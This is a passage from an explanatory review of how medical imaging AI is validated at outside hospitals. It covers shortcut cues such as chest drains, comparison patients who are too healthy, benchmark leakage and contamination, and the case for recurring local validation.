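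An outside hospital with a similar share of treated patients would probably also measure about 0.87. An emergency department where nobody has a drain yet might measure 0.77. The network therefore performs worst on untreated patients, for whom a mistake is most dangerous, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill while a treated one is usually harmless. DeGrave and colleagues warned that shared cues can inflate external scores for COVID-19 detectors in the same way.

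Newer models have a similar weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six vision-language models, which learn by matching radiographs to text. Five of the six detected pneumothorax better in NIH images with drains. The abstract reports this for all six, but the results exclude CXR-CLIP, which was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR. Drains can also produce a fairness gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax detection on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the patients for drains.

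Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked more closely at one of the six models, MedCLIP. They trained simple classifiers on its features from NIH radiographs and tested them on other NIH radiographs. The AUC was 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for those without.

This small gap is less reassuring than it looks. Each AUC appears to compare sick and healthy patients within one group, so it would not change if the model raised the scores of everyone with a drain by the same amount. Pedersen and colleagues did not report the comparison that Kina and Petersen used, between patients with a collapsed lung but no drain and patients with a drain but no collapsed lung.

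Their PadChest results contain a stronger hint of a shortcut. Two makes of scanner, Philips and one other, each supplied about half of the healthy test images, but 78 of the 82 pneumothorax images came from Philips machines. The AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on images from the other make, yet 0.875 on all of them together. To reach that pooled AUC, the classifier must have scored the pneumothorax image higher in at least 94% of the pairs that match a Philips pneumothorax image with a healthy image from the other make. It may have recognised the scanner, or the healthy patients scanned on the other make may have had clearer lungs.

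A team can check for shared cues in the outside hospital's images. It labels a sample for drains, view and type of machine, then calculates a separate AUC for patients whose cue suggests the wrong diagnosis. People should check the labels, because Pedersen and colleagues found a drain in three of five images they inspected, although software had labeled them as having none.

### Comparison patients who are too healthy

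An external test can also be too easy because the patients without the disease are otherwise healthy. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested how well four vision-language models distinguished the same 200 tuberculosis images from those of 800 healthy people, and then from those of 800 people who were sick but did not have tuberculosis. The AUC was lower in the second test for every model, by 0.075 to 0.306. MedSigLIP had the largest drop, from 0.953 to 0.647.

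On radiographs from two Vietnamese hospitals, the three medical models distinguished tuberculosis from normal images with AUCs of 0.780 to 0.945. When they had to distinguish tuberculosis from pneumonia or lung tumours, all three had AUCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate patients with those conditions as more likely to have tuberculosis than the patients who had it. Two of the study's other collections contain only tuberculosis and normal radiographs, so a model could do well on both and still be of little use in a clinic where many patients have other lung diseases.

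### Outside images the model has already seen

An outside collection can overlap heavily with the training data. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, checked three collections of brain MRI. They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and counted two images as copies if their pixel correlation was at least 0.98. By that measure, 82.9% of the second collection's 3,264 images were already in the first, which left only 559 for a fair external test.

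The problem was not visible in the scores. In the first collection, 28.8% of the official test images had a near-copy in the training set, but removing those test images raised balanced accuracy by an average of 0.009 across nine networks. A classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for a ResNet-50 that used the images. Vangala and colleagues recommend running a file-property baseline on every benchmark, since it takes minutes.

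With large pretrained models, the overlap is harder to trace. CheXficient had the highest AUC (0.878) on the Vietnamese radiographs in the tuberculosis study, but its developers had pretrained it on the same collection. MedCLIP's pretraining data include a pneumonia competition set made from NIH radiographs, so the NIH images are not a clean external test for MedCLIP either. In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes how vision-language models' training data and test benchmarks both draw on TCGA. Even if the patients differ, the training and test slides may come from the same hospitals.

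It is hard to tell afterwards what data a model was trained on. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four methods. Two of them also flagged BLIP-2, an older general model that is unlikely to have been trained on the medical questions. A third searched for near-copies of test images among 1.85 million published figures, but nearly all of the 20 closest matches were similar views of different patients.

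The fourth method compares the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the model was never trained on the file, the order should make no difference. On one benchmark, this method flagged all five newer models but not BLIP-2. It works only on models that assign probabilities to text, so it can't check an ordinary image classifier.

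A safer approach is to test on images released after the model. The TAIX-Ray radiographs from Aachen came out after every public model examined in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, but the claim that those models weren't trained on them still rests on the developers' descriptions of their training data. Restricted access also offers some protection. *CheXGenBench* (2025) argues that general image generators are unlikely to have been trained on MIMIC-CXR, because users have to sign an agreement to get it. This reasoning doesn't apply to medical models such as MedCLIP, whose developers openly used MIMIC-CXR for training.

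Developers can also spoil a clean outside test set by using it repeatedly during development. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop reporting lesions that software had erased from the image. They tested development versions on four outside datasets and changed the training in response, but did not record how many versions they tried. They therefore added 316 cases from four other datasets.

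On this fresh set, the final model reported 8.3% of the erased lesions, while three commercial models reported 31.5% to 42.3%. But it answered correctly on only 47.6% of the images that did show a lesion, compared with 74.1% for one commercial model. The final model had been correct on 84.9% in the main test, whose images came from the same sources as the training data.

Choosing the top-scoring of several versions inflates the score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions on an outside set where each AUC has a standard error of 0.04, and the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.8. The top-scoring version will score about 0.03 above the average by chance, which is as large as many published gains.

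### Bad results with other causes

A model may score worse at an outside hospital because the two hospitals labelled their images differently. If the gap closes after readers relabel a sample from both hospitals under one rule, the labels caused it. When DeGrave and colleagues relabelled their Spanish images, the gap remained, which made a shortcut more likely. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check that repeated the main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

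If the team suspects that sicker or healthier patients explain the result, it can sample patients from both hospitals so that each group has the same mix of ages, severity and other diseases. For the same reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* uses the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. The team should match on view and scanner only in a separate, later step, because these may be the shortcut itself and matching on them would hide it.

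The direction of a difference between collections can sometimes rule out an explanation. Akhtar and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on one tuberculosis collection. Its AUC was 0.999 on held-out images from that collection but 0.629 on each of two outside collections. Harder comparison patients can't explain the drop, because the negatives in the outside collections were all normal radiographs, while those in the training collection also included sick patients without tuberculosis. The drop could still come from a shortcut or from differences in the tuberculosis cases or the images.

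A difference in image format can lower a model's score at an outside hospital even if the model uses no shortcut. Some hospital files store black as white, and a team has to invert them and rescale the brightness before running the model. The team can check for a format problem by converting images from the training hospital to the outside hospital's format and testing the model on them. If the score falls by about as much as it did at the outside hospital, the format is probably the cause. If the model's predictions on the converted images mostly shift towards one diagnosis, the model may have learned to use the format as a cue in training.

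With too few cases, no check can tell these causes apart. Pedersen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.852 for one make of scanner, but only four of those images showed pneumothorax, so a few different patients could have changed the figure considerably. The team needs more positive cases before it looks for an explanation.

### What each pattern of scores supports

The table shows invented AUCs before and after the correction. The changes are assumed to be larger than the uncertainty from the number of patients and training runs.

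| Internal | Reversed-correlation | External | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.81 | The model relies less on the cue and works better at this hospital | A second outside hospital with different scanners and patients |
| 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.75 | The model relies less on the cue, but patients here gain nothing overall | Outside patients for whom the cue is wrong, scored separately |
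| 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.75 → 0.81 | The model improved, but not by giving up this cue | An uncorrected model with the same extra data or image changes |
| 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.68 | The correction removed signs of disease along with the cue | A weaker correction, tested on data with no link between cue and disease |
| 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.75 | The correction did nothing | Whether the corrected images or features still reveal the cue |
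| 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.75 → 0.75 | This cue was not the problem | Labels, patients and image format, then other cues |
| 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.87 | The cue works at the outside hospital too, or the model has already seen its images | Patients without the cue, and a collection released after the model |

The last row is the easiest to misread. The external score started high and fell after the correction, so a team with only internal and external scores would discard the correction. If the shortcut was chest drains, the team could be throwing out the version that finds untreated patients.

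### One external test or repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that an external test shouldn't be the final proof that a model works. Researchers often choose outside datasets for their availability, and patients and practices change later. Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test regularly. A hospital could start with old records, then run the model in silent mode and compare its recorded output with the true diagnoses. It could then fine-tune the model on the data collected.

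They make this argument especially for models that use information about how a hospital works. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. An image classifier that responds to the word "PORTABLE" also uses such information, although it isn't supposed to.

Local tests don't solve the problem of shared cues. If most pneumothorax patients at a hospital have drains, a model that detects drains instead of pneumothorax will keep scoring well there, however often the hospital repeats the test. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new local shortcuts.

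Earlier in 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, had also argued that one external test is not enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. But it called for more and better validation studies, along with monitoring and updating. *From bedside to bench* likewise calls repeated external validation essential for any tool meant for use elsewhere. *TRIAGE* treats external validation as a primary safety requirement in high-stakes settings and prefers tests at several institutions, with results reported for each.

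*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a sensible compromise, with local and silent testing for a model that one hospital will use and external testing when developers claim that it works more widely. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* adds that the outside data must really differ, for example in scanners, protocols or patients.

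Neither external nor local testing is routine. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of medical AI, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of its records. Of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Well-resourced hospitals run these checks more often. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reports that rural hospitals lack the staff, equipment and data to validate models themselves. A small hospital may also see too few cases of a disease to measure a model's performance precisely.

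Local testing can't replace external testing of a correction, because good results at one hospital don't support a claim about hospitals that supplied no data. External results also don't show whether the model still works at a particular hospital after that hospital buys a new scanner. A hospital that wants to know whether the correction helps should run the uncorrected model silently alongside the corrected one. Each round of local testing also needs new patients, because any the hospital used for fine-tuning are now part of the training data.
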